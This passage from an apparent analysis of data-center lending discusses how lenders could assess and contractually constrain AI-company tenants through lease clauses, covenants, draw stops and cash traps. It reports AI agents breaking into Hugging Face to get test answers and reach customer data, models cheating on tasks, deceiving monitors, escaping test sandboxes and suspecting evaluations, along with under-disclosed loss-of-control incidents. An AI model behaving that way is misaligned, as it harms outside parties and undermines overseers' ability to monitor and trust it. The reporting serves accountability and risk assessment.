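California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and that they accessed five customer datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

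A lender should pay most attention to two numbers in the complaint, which states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a lender that relied on the company's public statements would have known of at most a third of the incidents. The count may depend on what qualifies as an incident, and the undisclosed ones may be minor.

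Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and that its models had cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replies in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He says that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to children and adults. OpenAI responded to those suits by pointing to ChatGPT's protections for children and promising further improvements.

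METR's work supports parts of both accounts. Its August investigation also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so the complaint is not the only source for that number. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When METR's tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR test its monitoring and for making changes.

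The suit could also affect OpenAI's ability to pay rent, but how much is hard to predict. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the foundation and the operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation by both, the penalty would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could cost more than the fines.

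### Where two careful lenders could disagree

Suppose two lenders read all of this and apply the same three tiers. The first puts Anthropic in the low tier. METR has assessed the company from inside, the UK institute has published an account of its incident, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. The lender counts the replay as outside confirmation of the fix and considers the Cathedral intrusion too minor to be a serious incident.

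The second lender puts Anthropic in the middle tier because the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. The same institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't. The second lender might add that METR studied the speed of research more than how safely the company conducts it, and that exposing customers' details did harm outsiders.

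The second lender has the better argument, at least until someone finds a convincing way to test models that suspect they are being tested. That may take a while, and until then hardly any leading developer would reach the low tier. A lender that wanted a usable low tier would have to relax the criteria, and should admit doing so.

They would also disagree about OpenAI. The first lender treats California's complaint as an allegation. It puts OpenAI in the middle tier until a court finds that the company misled people, because OpenAI brought in METR, published reports and improved its monitoring. The second lender puts OpenAI in the high tier because the figure of more than 80 incidents reportedly came from the company, which the lender considers good evidence that the public got an incomplete account.

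This dispute would be easier to settle, because either lender could ask OpenAI for a confidential list of the undisclosed incidents and its reasons for not publishing them. If most were trivial, the second lender should move OpenAI down a tier. If OpenAI refused to answer, the first lender should consider moving it up a tier.

The results don't give either lender a reliable ranking of the two companies. Pusateri has a point about other developers, since an Anthropic model also attacked a real target during a test. OpenAI's incident was much worse, because its agents broke into another company. But California investigated OpenAI with a subpoena, and nobody has reported a similar state investigation of Anthropic, so some of the difference between their records may come from closer scrutiny of OpenAI.

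### One company, many buildings

These findings describe whole companies, but a data-center loan pays for one site. A lender may well have financed the building that housed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Inspecting that building would probably have revealed nothing, because the failures were in how OpenAI designed and monitored its tests.

A bad finding about a company also doesn't show that a particular site is dangerous. Anthropic might use one data center to train its most capable models and another only to answer customers' questions with an older model. The lender to the second site would have less reason to worry about dangerous new abilities, though it would still care about misuse. A lender could tell which kind of site it was financing only if it got a reliable answer in step three, and that answer might change the following month.

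Findings about a company also go out of date faster than a building does. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) compares how often Anthropic's models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A lender that judged Anthropic on the Mythos 5 figure would have had a badly outdated number within five months.

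Some of a tenant's conduct varies by site, and a lender could examine that part locally. It could ask whether the building will hold the weights of unreleased models, which of the landlord's or neocloud's staff can log in, and whether the machines used for risky tests can reach the internet. OpenAI said after the July attack that it was setting up more isolated test environments. An engineer could check that claim at a particular building, with the tenant's cooperation.

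For everything else, a lender with five loans that depend on the same AI company would use the same findings for each. If those findings were wrong, it would misjudge all five.

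## How could a loan or lease bind the tenant's conduct?

A lender that has checked an AI company and is uneasy about how it tests its models may want the company to promise to do better. A promise in the loan agreement would bind only the project company. That company is a property developer and can't make its tenant test models carefully, so its promise that the tenant will do so is worth very little.

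The lender needs the tenant's own promise, in the lease or in a separate contract, and has some influence over both. Sahotay (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, observes that the customer's lease "has become the credit" and that lenders' needs increasingly affect how operators draft it. A contract that lenders would accept for a 5-megawatt site may be impossible to finance above 100 megawatts. Lenders already use this influence on matters such as renewals and the risk of delay, and they could raise the tenant's conduct at the same stage.

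Tenants would resist terms that bind their conduct. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes tenants that keep landlords out of the premises, hide their names from the public and ask for extra time to fix defaults. Even the landlord's right to end the lease after a default is a major point of negotiation.

### Conditions before the first payment

A condition precedent is something that must happen before the lender has to pay out the loan, though the borrower doesn't promise that it will happen. The lenders to the TikTok campus in Norway used such conditions to get an amended customer contract and an agreement with TikTok. A lender worried about AI could hold back its money until it had the tenant's answers to a know-your-tenant check and a lease with the conduct terms it wanted.

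A condition on payment is useless once the lender has paid, but lenders usually pay out construction and equipment loans in stages, so they can apply conditions before each payment. The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Loan Documentation* (2014) treats both the original closing and later drawdowns as occasions to deal with environmental and social problems.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan now has a condition close to what a lender would need. The *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which took effect at the end of 2025, requires the borrower to confirm a fact about its AI customer's contract each time it draws on the loan. An officer of the borrower must sign a certificate about the "Terms & Conditions" section of an order under the OpenAI contract. The public copy blacks out what the officer certifies, which is probably something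 commercial.

The officer certifies only to the borrower's "actual knowledge," so an officer who had never asked OpenAI could sign honestly. A lender interested in conduct should require the borrower to ask the customer in writing before the officer certifies. CoreWeave (2026) disclosed another $3.1 billion loan in May 2026, again led by Morgan Stanley and MUFG, so wording that those banks add to one loan could easily reappear in the next.

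### Statements of fact

Loan agreements also contain representations, which are statements of fact that one party makes and the other relies on. In Galaxy's *Credit Agreement* (2025), for a data-center loan from Deutsche Bank, the borrower makes representations about its compliance with laws and its main project contracts. A landlord can vouch for its own permits, but it does not know whether its tenant ran the safety tests the tenant says it ran.

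Tenants also make statements in their contracts. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a lease that the developer's subsidiary signed with CoreWeave in August 2025, covering six halls totaling 150 megawatts. CoreWeave states in the lease that US sanctions don't apply to it, its affiliates, its owners or its staff. In CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, OpenAI makes a narrower statement about sanctions, and makes it "continuously," so it has to remain true. A similar statement about safety would look quite ordinary in either contract.

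The lease also requires CoreWeave to sign an estoppel certificate on request, and current and prospective lenders may rely on it. In such a certificate, a tenant typically confirms that the lease is in force and that the landlord isn't in default. A lender could ask CoreWeave to also confirm that no government has an AI enforcement case open against it, though that statement would cover only the date of the certificate. CoreWeave has to sign only the form attached to the lease or another that it finds reasonably acceptable, so the lender should get the statement into the form before the parties sign the lease.

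### Reporting covenants

A covenant lasts longer. The best-established covenants about harm to outsiders come from Principle 8 of the Equator Principles. In every project loan within their scope, the borrower promises to obey the host country's environmental and social laws and permits in all material respects. For projects in Categories A and B, it also promises to:

- follow its environmental and social management plans during construction and operation
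- report on its compliance at least once a year
- close the site under an agreed plan, where that is appropriate

The promise to follow the plans is the useful one for a lender interested in AI, because anything the bank gets into a plan becomes a contractual duty without a new covenant. A plan for Hubbard could require Nexus to collect a yearly safety report from Anthropic and pass it to the banks. Only Anthropic could supply that report, so Nexus would need a matching promise from Anthropic in the lease.

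When a member bank refinances a project, it must take reasonable measures to carry the old obligations into the new documents. Hubbard would probably lose that protection, because the banks plan to replace their loan with bonds, which the principles don't cover.

CoreWeave's lenders already receive detailed reports that depend on its AI customer. Since February 2026, the borrower has had to meet this test every month:

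**(amounts billed or received + new money from the owners) ÷ projected contract income ≥ 0.85**

Both figures in the ratio cover three months. If the lenders' financial model projected $300 million, the borrower would have to show at least $255 million. The borrower also had to provide some other updates monthly until May 2026, and had to try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm the information in them. A lender that wanted an independent expert to confirm a safety report could use similar wording.

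OpenAI must also tell CoreWeave within 72 hours if it learns of a security incident affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information, and must warn CoreWeave if it can't pay its fees or expects to become unable to within four months. If OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company such as Hugging Face, OpenAI wouldn't have to report it under either rule unless the attack also compromised CoreWeave or left OpenAI short of money, so CoreWeave might have no warning from OpenAI to pass on to its lenders.

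### Flow-down clauses and the cannabis precedent

A flow-down clause would put the matching promise in the lease, and the loan agreement can stop the landlord from weakening it. The borrower in CoreWeave's loan may not change an important provision of a major project contract in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders. For other material changes, it needs the consent of each lead bank (Morgan Stanley or MUFG) that still holds more than half of its original share of the loan.

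American property lenders have used this method against cannabis businesses. Their loan agreements commonly forbid the landlord to rent to these businesses, even in states that license them, and the landlord puts a similar ban in its leases. Lenders adopted the practice because federal law treated cannabis as an illegal drug even where states allowed it, and the federal government could try to seize a building used to sell it. Lenders thus controlled what occupants did even when the occupants weren't parties to the loan.

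This is a good precedent for the structure of a clause on AI conduct, but a weaker one for its content. A cannabis shop puts the lender's collateral at legal risk, while a careless model release usually wouldn't. Landlords can also recognize a cannabis shop. The data-center landlord STACK bans controlled substances, explosives, weapons and wet-cell batteries from its buildings. A guard at the door could enforce most of that list, but couldn't tell whether a tenant had tested its model for help with biological weapons.

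The landlord might also be unwilling to enforce the clause because it wants to keep the tenant's rent. Landlord and tenant are especially close at a site in Hale County, Texas, which a company called FS AB leases to Fluidstack. The *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), filed by TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, lists the same London address for legal notices to both companies, care of Fluidstack. Google, which supports the rent, obtained a promise that Fluidstack would enforce the lease as an arm's-length deal. A lender relying on FS AB to police Fluidstack's conduct would want at least a similar promise.

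### Permitted use and compliance with law

Most leases limit what the tenant may do in the building and require it to obey the law. CoreWeave may use the Applied Digital halls to install and run computer equipment and for "general datacenter use." It may not damage the property or interfere with radio, television and similar signals. Training a dangerous model would be a permitted use under these terms.

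CoreWeave must also ensure that it and the "Tenant Parties" comply with all applicable laws when using the space. These include future laws, so a new federal statute on AI could apply without an amendment to the lease. But the lease defines applicable laws as those of authorities with jurisdiction over the property. If Anthropic's leases at Hubbard used the same definition and Anthropic broke California's AI safety law, it could argue that it had not breached its leases, because California has no jurisdiction over land in Texas.

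The definition of Tenant Parties may leave another gap. It covers customers that put their own equipment in the halls, but customers that only use CoreWeave's machines are a separate category, "Tenant Space Customer," which the compliance clause doesn't mention. A landlord could argue that running a customer's model is CoreWeave's own use of the space, or that the customer is a licensee, but it would have to win on one of those points before it could enforce the clause in such cases.

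The landlord can't easily close these gaps by itself. It may change the building's rules to promote safety, care, cleanliness and good order on the property, but it can't interfere with the permitted use. Breaking a rule isn't a default unless it is one of the seven labeled "Critical to Operations." The landlord has also promised not to do anything that would result in a new law limiting the permitted use, unless CoreWeave consents.

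STACK's rules allow tenants to use its premises "solely for lawful purposes." This wording is simpler but not much stronger, because training a model is a lawful purpose even if the company breaks a reporting rule while doing it.

Among these documents, the services agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave has the broadest promise to obey the law. OpenAI must obey all applicable local, state, national and international laws, require its users to do the same, and follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. On its face, this covers far more of OpenAI's conduct than a lease like Applied Digital's would.

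But CoreWeave gave up nearly every means of enforcing the promise. If OpenAI or its users use the service illegally or violate the use policy, CoreWeave can't end the contract. Its only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers certain claims that others bring against CoreWeave. CoreWeave can suspend service only for unpaid bills, agreed maintenance, events beyond its control, a legal order or a binding demand from a regulator.

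CoreWeave would also struggle to detect a violation. It is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data except where the law requires it, and it has neither the duty nor the right to search the data for legal problems. It can collect figures such as uptime and capacity in use, if they don't reveal the data. A lender could get those figures from CoreWeave and still not know what OpenAI was doing.

These exact terms may not govern the machines behind the $2.6 billion loan, because the public copy of the services agreement was signed in May 2025 and the loan documents refer to an agreement dated March 7. But CoreWeave would have had little reason to demand much stricter terms from the same customer two months earlier.

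### Limits on subletting

A conduct clause is of little use if the tenant can hand the space to someone else. Under the Applied Digital lease, CoreWeave generally needs the landlord's consent to sublet or transfer the lease, and the landlord can't withhold it unreasonably. The landlord learns the proposed occupant's name, finances and owners. It would have a stronger case for refusing a reckless AI company if the lease listed poor safety conduct as a reasonable ground for refusal. Otherwise, a court might decide that the landlord could consider only the rent and the building.

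CoreWeave can avoid this process by signing a colocation agreement, which lets a customer install its own computers in the halls without becoming a subtenant. The agreement doesn't need the landlord's consent, although the customer must comply with the lease and the law. Selling cloud services on CoreWeave's own machines probably doesn't count as a transfer either. So the landlord could approve every subtenant without ever learning which AI company used most of the power.

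Landlords can get strict limits on a tenant's conduct when they need them. CoreWeave is not allowed to make certain deals in which an occupant's fees depend on the occupant's profits, because such fees could cause tax trouble for a landlord that is, or wants to become, a real estate investment trust. An AI company's safety record does not affect the landlord's taxes in this way, so a lender would have to press for limits related to safety.

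### Direct agreements

The most reliable approach is for the tenant to make its promise to the lender. Large leases often provide for a subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement between the two. Under this agreement, the lease ranks behind the mortgage, the lender agrees not to evict a tenant that keeps to the lease, and the tenant agrees to accept whoever takes over the building as its landlord. A lender could add a promise about conduct to the same document.

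A lender that wants the lease to bind the tenant's conduct would have to ask before the lease is signed. In the Applied Digital lease, CoreWeave agreed to sign an attached form with any commercially reasonable changes a lender requires, as long as they don't materially increase CoreWeave's obligations or affect its rights. A lender that got involved after signing could correct the form's details, but it couldn't insist on a new duty to report AI incidents.

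An outsider can obtain substantial rights by negotiating directly, as Google did at the Fluidstack sites. Cipher's *Recognition Agreement* (2025), for a site in Mitchell County, Texas, has nearly the same terms as TeraWulf's. The landlord must notify Google before ending Fluidstack's lease for a default, and Google may fix the default itself. Google has also agreed to sign a support agreement with the landlord's lenders and to accept their reasonable revisions.

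All of this is meant to keep the rent paid. Google has to step in only if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay. After any other default, Google may choose whether to take over the lease. If it declines and the landlord ends the lease, Google's support ends too. A lender should therefore be cautious about making misconduct a reason to end a lease like this, because it could lose both the tenant and the guarantor.

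The TeraWulf agreement also lets Google call, up to twice a year, for an independent audit of the landlord's compliance with the lease. The landlord must give the auditor access and documents, and has 60 days to fix a serious breach. A lender could use almost all of this wording to require an audit of the tenant's safety practices instead.

Where the agreement deals with AI companies, it mainly protects them. If Google takes over the lease, it must offer up to a year's continued access to any Fluidstack customer whose services need at least 160 megawatts. The customer can enforce this right even though it hasn't signed the agreement. A lease could similarly give a lender the right to enforce the tenant's promises without signing it. In return for access, the customer must sign an access agreement with Google, answer for any damage its staff do to the space and follow Google's reasonable policies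 at the site. None of the duties listed concerns how the customer develops AI.

CoreWeave's loan documents mention another contract that might matter, an "Interparty Agreement." New OpenAI orders fall under the loan's definition of the services agreement only if they refer to the Interparty Agreement. The amendment doesn't identify who signed that agreement or what they promised, so it's unclear whether OpenAI has any direct obligation to the lenders.

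### The missing text

The public copies omit some of the terms that a lender would most want to copy.

| Document | Missing from the public copy | What it might settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Digital lease | Time allowed to fix defaults, landlord's access, confidentiality, financial statements, and the attached schedules | Whether the landlord can inspect the halls and tell a lender what it finds |
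| CoreWeave services agreement | Acceptable use policy and the caps on liability | Which uses OpenAI promised to avoid |
| CoreWeave loan amendment | The facts about OpenAI's order that the borrower certifies | Whether the lenders track anything besides payment |
| TeraWulf and Cipher agreements | The capacity figure used to decide when Google may refuse a lease | How firm Google's support is early in the lease |

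Confidentiality terms can keep information from a lender even when the lender is a party to the deal. Under STACK's rules, a landlord may show the lease to its employees, agents and professional advisers, but needs the tenant's consent to show it to most others, apparently including a bank. CoreWeave is allowed to reveal OpenAI's identity to institutional lenders that need to know it and will keep it secret. A conduct clause should therefore come with permission to share whatever the tenant reports.

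### Three sample clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and real ones would need several pages of definitions. They assume the AI company is the tenant, as at Hubbard. If the tenant were a neocloud, it would have to put the same promises into its contract with the AI company. The tenant makes each promise to the lender as well as the landlord, so the lender doesn't have to depend on the landlord to enforce it.

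**Illustration: compliance with AI law**

> The Tenant promises the Landlord and the Lender that it will comply in all material respects with every law that applies to its development, testing, security or release of AI models, wherever it does that work. The Tenant breaches this promise only if a court or regulator finally determines that the Tenant broke such a law, or if the Tenant admits in writing that it did.

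The word "wherever" closes the gap in the Applied Digital definition, since a violation in California would count against a tenant in Texas. The subject matter is still a little vague, because a privacy law might or might not be a law about developing AI. A list of statutes would be clearer but would soon be out of date, so a careful lender would use the general words and add examples.

This clause's main strength is that the tenant can't rewrite the law by itself. But the tenant can lobby, and the clause would cover less if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. It also doesn't cover voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

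If the clause required a final finding, a landlord could verify a breach by reading the judgment, but the judgment might come years after the conduct. A bank that expects to sell its loan within two years may have done so before California's suit against OpenAI ends. If OpenAI settled without admitting anything, there would be no breach. Without the requirement, the clause would take effect sooner, but a property company would have to decide whether its tenant had broken a technical law. Most landlords would do that badly, and a tenant with good lawyers wouldn't agree to such a clause.

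**Illustration: notice of incidents and audits**

> The Tenant shall send the Landlord and the Lender:
>
> (a) a summary of any AI incident report that it files with a government, within 72 hours of filing;
>
> (b) notice that an AI system it developed or operates has entered another party's computers without permission, or that someone has stolen its model weights, within 72 hours of learning of either event; and
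>
> (c) the scope, conclusions and list of failures from any independent audit of its AI safety controls, within ten business days of receiving them.
>
> Each January, a senior officer shall certify, after asking the responsible staff, that the Tenant has sent every notice due. The Tenant may omit details that would help an attacker.

This is the most precise of the three. Part (a) depends on whether the tenant filed a document. Part (b) would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would miss many of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint if they never went beyond OpenAI's own systems. A lender could ask for notice of every "loss of control," but then the tenant would decide what those words meant.

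The tenant can still affect what it has to report. It hires the auditor and could order a narrow audit, so part (c) requires it to report the audit's scope as well as its conclusions. It could also avoid looking for incidents, since the duty in part (b) begins only when it learns of one.

If no notice arrives, the landlord can't tell whether nothing happened or the tenant kept quiet. The January certificate helps. If a lawsuit later reveals that the tenant knew in June about a break-in, the lender can compare that date with the certificate and show that the certificate was false, without knowing anything about AI.

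Bondholders who received private news of a serious incident might have to stop trading the bonds, as well as the tenant's shares if it was a listed company. To avoid this, incident notices could go to one bank or trustee, which would hold them for the other lenders under agreed rules.

**Illustration: keeping to the published safety framework**

> The Tenant promises the Landlord and the Lender that it will follow, in all material respects, the AI safety framework it has published as of the date of this Lease. If the Tenant publishes a new version, it will continue to follow the old one until an independent reviewer acceptable to the Lender confirms that the new version is no weaker overall.

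A lender could use the safety framework a company has already written instead of inventing its own standard for testing models. But companies don't write these frameworks as contracts, and the frameworks often let the company judge whether a model has reached a threshold or a safeguard is adequate. Anthropic, for example, judged for itself that it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress. If it had decided otherwise, a landlord would have found it very hard to prove a breach.

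The second sentence prevents the tenant from escaping the promise by publishing a weaker framework, but it might also leave the tenant stuck with a bad rule. A test that made sense in 2026 could be useless by 2030, and a company that replaced it with a better one would technically be in breach until the reviewer approved the change. "No weaker overall" is also vague. If a new framework strengthened protection against theft but dropped a promise to delay risky releases, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it was weaker overall.

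The landlord couldn't tell from the building whether the company had followed the framework. The reviewer, or an auditor with access to the company's records, would have to check. The lender should settle who pays for that check before signing.

The promise could also make frameworks worse. If any sentence a company published might put its leases at risk, its lawyers would have a strong reason to cut the specific commitments and keep the vague ones. A company with a dozen landlords might also have to follow a dozen versions of its framework, each fixed on the day it signed a different lease. The company would do better to sign one promise covering all its sites and have each lease and loan refer to it.

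## What could a lender do if the tenant broke the terms?

Suppose an AI company signs a lease that requires it to report serious incidents. A year later, a lawsuit reveals that its agents broke into another company's computers and that the AI company told neither the landlord nor the lender. The tenant has clearly breached the lease, and the lender's remedies range from sending a warning letter to taking the building.

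Most of those remedies are used against the borrower, which did nothing wrong. *Ensuring That Loan Documents Address Equator Principles and Trade Sanctions* (Yaqub, Sharma and Olive, 2014) describes the same problem with sanctions clauses. If another party commits the breach and the lender calls a default, the borrower can only claim against that party under the contract between them. In a data-center loan, the borrower would have to sue the tenant that pays it rent.

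| Remedy | Who bears the cost first | How fast it works | When a lender can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for information | Tenant, in staff time | Days or weeks | Throughout the loan |
| Repair plan | Whoever has to make the repair | One to several months | Throughout the loan |
| Margin ratchet | Landlord, unless the lease passes it on | From the next test date, often yearly | Throughout, if the loan has one |
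| Draw stop | Landlord and its builders, then the tenant | At the next payment, often within a month | Until the lenders have paid out the loan |
| Cash trap | Landlord's owners and junior lenders | At the next distribution of cash | Once rent is coming in |
| Default and early repayment | Landlord and its owners | After any repair period and a lenders' vote | Throughout the loan |
| Seizure of the building | Owners, then perhaps the lenders | Months or years | After a default |

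The best public guide to how these loans work is Galaxy's $1.4 billion loan from Deutsche Bank, which pays for a Texas data center that CoreWeave leases. The loan has no terms on AI conduct, but a lender that added them would probably enforce them through remedies like those already in this loan.

### Questions and repairs

Galaxy's lenders may visit the site and examine the landlord's books. The lenders and their agent share one visit a quarter, and none of them may go more than twice a year. A default lifts those limits, but even then a visit must not cause the landlord to breach a lease. Visits would show the lenders the cooling pumps but not how an AI company tests its models, so they could usefully demand that information only if the tenant had promised to report it.

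If the answers are bad, the usual next step is a repair plan. Under the current Equator rules, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 8*, a bank works with a client that has broken an environmental or social covenant to bring the project back into compliance. If the client misses an agreed deadline, the bank may use harsher remedies, including calling a default.

Galaxy's loan shows how strict a repair plan can be. If construction misses a milestone, the borrower has three business days to propose a plan that the lenders accept. The delay must normally end within 60 days or by 120 days before the date when CoreWeave could end its lease over the delay, whichever comes first. For many other broken promises, the borrower has 30 days to fix the breach.

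An AI company could send a missing incident report well within 30 days, but rebuilding its monitoring of agents might take longer. If model weights were stolen, a plan could only try to prevent another theft, since it couldn't recover the weights. The lender would also want an outside evaluator to confirm the work, much as an engineer confirms progress on a building.

### What a margin ratchet would cost

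JPMorgan underwrote a loan of roughly $1 billion to build an EdgeConneX data center leased to CoreWeave, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan underwrites loan for EdgeConneX data center under lease with CoreWeave*. The loan cost 3.75 percentage points over SOFR. The report mentions no ratchet, but suppose the rate rose by 0.10 points whenever the tenant broke a conduct clause:

**$1 billion × 0.10% = $1 million a year**

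EdgeConneX would pay this, unless its lease let it pass the cost on to CoreWeave.

The rent at that center isn't public, but Galaxy's loan gives a rough minimum for a center of similar size. Galaxy's debt cost about 9% a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Locks in $1.4B Deutsche Bank Loan at ~9%* (2025). Once CoreWeave owes full rent, the project must also pass a quarterly test of whether its income is at least 1.40 times its debt payments. A $1 billion loan on those terms would need this much income to cover the interest alone:

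**$1 billion × 9% × 1.40 = $126 million a year**

The ratchet is 0.8% of that. The true rent is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out repayments of principal.

The amount is much smaller relative to what CoreWeave earns from such a building. Galaxy's $1.4 billion went toward 133 megawatts of computing capacity (Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Locks in 800 MW at Galaxy's Helios Campus in Texas*). Another developer, EdgeCore, borrowed $1.5 billion for about 114 megawatts (Davis Polk's *EdgeCore Digital Infrastructure $1.5 billion financing of two data centers*). At those rates, $1 billion of debt supports roughly 76 to 95 megawatts.

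Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave*, a newsletter analysis of the company's filings, that CoreWeave charges $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on its four- and five-year contracts. At those rates, it would take in about $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion a year from the building. Even if CoreWeave paid the whole ratchet, it would take in that much revenue in four to six hours.

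Lenders already use ratchets in sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rates depend on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. In Asia, data-center lenders increasingly tie rates to energy efficiency, carbon-free electricity or water use, according to Mayer Brown's *Data Center Projects in Asia*. The adjustments are usually about 0.02 to 0.10 percentage points, so the example above is at the high end.

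Ordinary market movements change borrowing rates by far more than a tenth of a point. Strong investor demand took 0.50 points off the rate on a loan that CoreWeave closed in May 2026. It also took 0.25 points off the rate on a $4.35 billion loan in December, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that the developer Applied Digital paid 7% on bonds for a CoreWeave data center, down from 10% the previous November. After a three-point drop, a borrower would hardly notice an increase of a tenth of a point.

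A lender could use a bigger ratchet. To cost CoreWeave 1% of its revenue from the building, the rate would have to rise by about 1.5 to 2.4 points. But if the landlord had to pay, a two-point rise would take its interest rate from 9% to 11%. A landlord that only just passed the 1.40 test would then fall to about 1.15 and default because of its tenant's conduct. CoreWeave's own loans leave little more room. The one it closed in August 2026 has a minimum of 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

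A ratchet that large makes sense only if the tenant pays it, for instance as extra rent. Lawyers would have to draft it carefully, because courts often refuse to enforce a charge they consider a penalty, and a lender that has received every payment on time would struggle to show a loss.

The trigger also has to be measurable. In Global Legal Group's *Environmental, Social & Governance Law 2025* (2025), lawyers at Milbank advise that targets for sustainability-linked bonds should be measurable and reportable, such as cuts in emissions. "Sent every incident notice on time" would meet that standard, but "tests its models carefully" would not. Oddly, the lender also earns more when the tenant misbehaves. The contract could avoid this by requiring the extra money to be spent on an independent audit of the tenant.

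### Stopping construction money

A draw stop is much stronger. The lender still has the money it hasn't yet lent, so it doesn't have to sue anyone or seize anything, and the tenant is waiting for the building.

Before the lenders make each payment, Galaxy's borrower has to submit a certificate, and the lenders' technical consultant has to review it. No default may be outstanding, and nothing may have happened since the last payment that could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect. Because the condition covers a "default" as well as an "event of default," lenders can normally hold back money while the borrower still has time to fix the problem. A lender worried about AI could add a condition that the tenant has sent every incident notice due, without making a missing notice a default.

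The threat is large compared with a ratchet. If the $1 billion center opened a month late, CoreWeave would lose roughly $130 million to $200 million of revenue but avoid some costs. An AI company that needed the machines to train its next model might care even more about the delay.

But the lender can threaten to stop draws only for a short time. Apart from one possible later payment, Galaxy's lenders stop paying out at completion or after 36 months, whichever comes first. They signed the loan in August 2025 and expected CoreWeave to start receiving power in early 2026. The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Completes Phase I of Helios Data Center* reports that Galaxy delivered the 133 megawatts on schedule. So the lenders probably had about a year in which a draw stop could have hurt, while the lease lasts 15 years.

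Loans for chips may give lenders a better chance to act on a breach, because the lender pays out the money as the machines are installed. A tenant might already be training models on the first machines while it waits for the lender to pay for the rest.

A draw stop often hurts the builders and the landlord first, rather than the tenant that broke the terms. The builders go unpaid while the landlord keeps paying interest on what it has already borrowed. Interest on $700 million at 9% is about $5 million a month. Galaxy's parent company has also guaranteed completion, so it might have to cover the shortfall.

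A draw stop could help the tenant that caused it. If the landlord misses a delivery date because the lender withheld money, the tenant may gain the right to leave, as CoreWeave would if Galaxy fell far enough behind. A tenant that had found cheaper space elsewhere might welcome that right. The lease should extend the landlord's deadlines when the tenant's breach causes the delay.

The lender can't withhold funding for long either, since a half-finished data center is poor collateral. It could credibly threaten to stop funding for a few weeks over a missing safety report, but stopping for a year would probably hurt the lender more than the tenant.

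A lender could also make the tenant's conduct reports part of the project's completion test. The Equator Principles guidance of 2014 explains that a project's owners often remain liable for its debt until the project passes this test, which can include an independent consultant's report on environmental and social compliance. Adding the conduct reports would give the owners a strong reason to press the tenant for them, although it would be unfair to keep the owners liable for years because the tenant refused.

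### Trapping the cash

Once the building is running, the rent usually goes into an account that the lenders control. Under a cash trap, any money left after debt payments and running costs stays in that account instead of going to the owners.

The tenant pays the same rent as before, so it loses nothing directly. The owners lose their income, and so do any lenders that depend on the surplus. At Hubbard, these would include Eagle Point and probably Google. Google might then press Anthropic to fix the problem, and it has more influence over Anthropic than a bank does.

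CoreWeave's loans already link cash traps to its customers' contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found four loans, including one tied to OpenAI, in which a material breach "giving rise to termination rights" triggers a cash trap. As of late November 2026, CoreWeave had not disclosed that any of these traps had been triggered.

The trap's trigger refers to termination rights, and CoreWeave can't end its OpenAI contract over illegal use, so illegal use probably wouldn't trigger the trap. A lender that wanted it to would have to name illegal use as a separate trigger.

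### Why a lender may not want a default

Galaxy's loan treats some breaches by the tenant, CoreWeave, as the borrower's default. In general, if CoreWeave breaks its lease and doesn't fix the breach in the time allowed, and this gives the landlord the right to end the lease, the lenders can cancel any part of the loan they haven't paid out. They can also demand immediate repayment of the whole debt, with interest and any prepayment charge.

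The project company can't repay $1.4 billion from a year's rent, so it would have to find a new lender. If one was willing to ignore the tenant's conduct, the tenant could carry on as before. The landlord would pay the fees and perhaps a higher interest rate.

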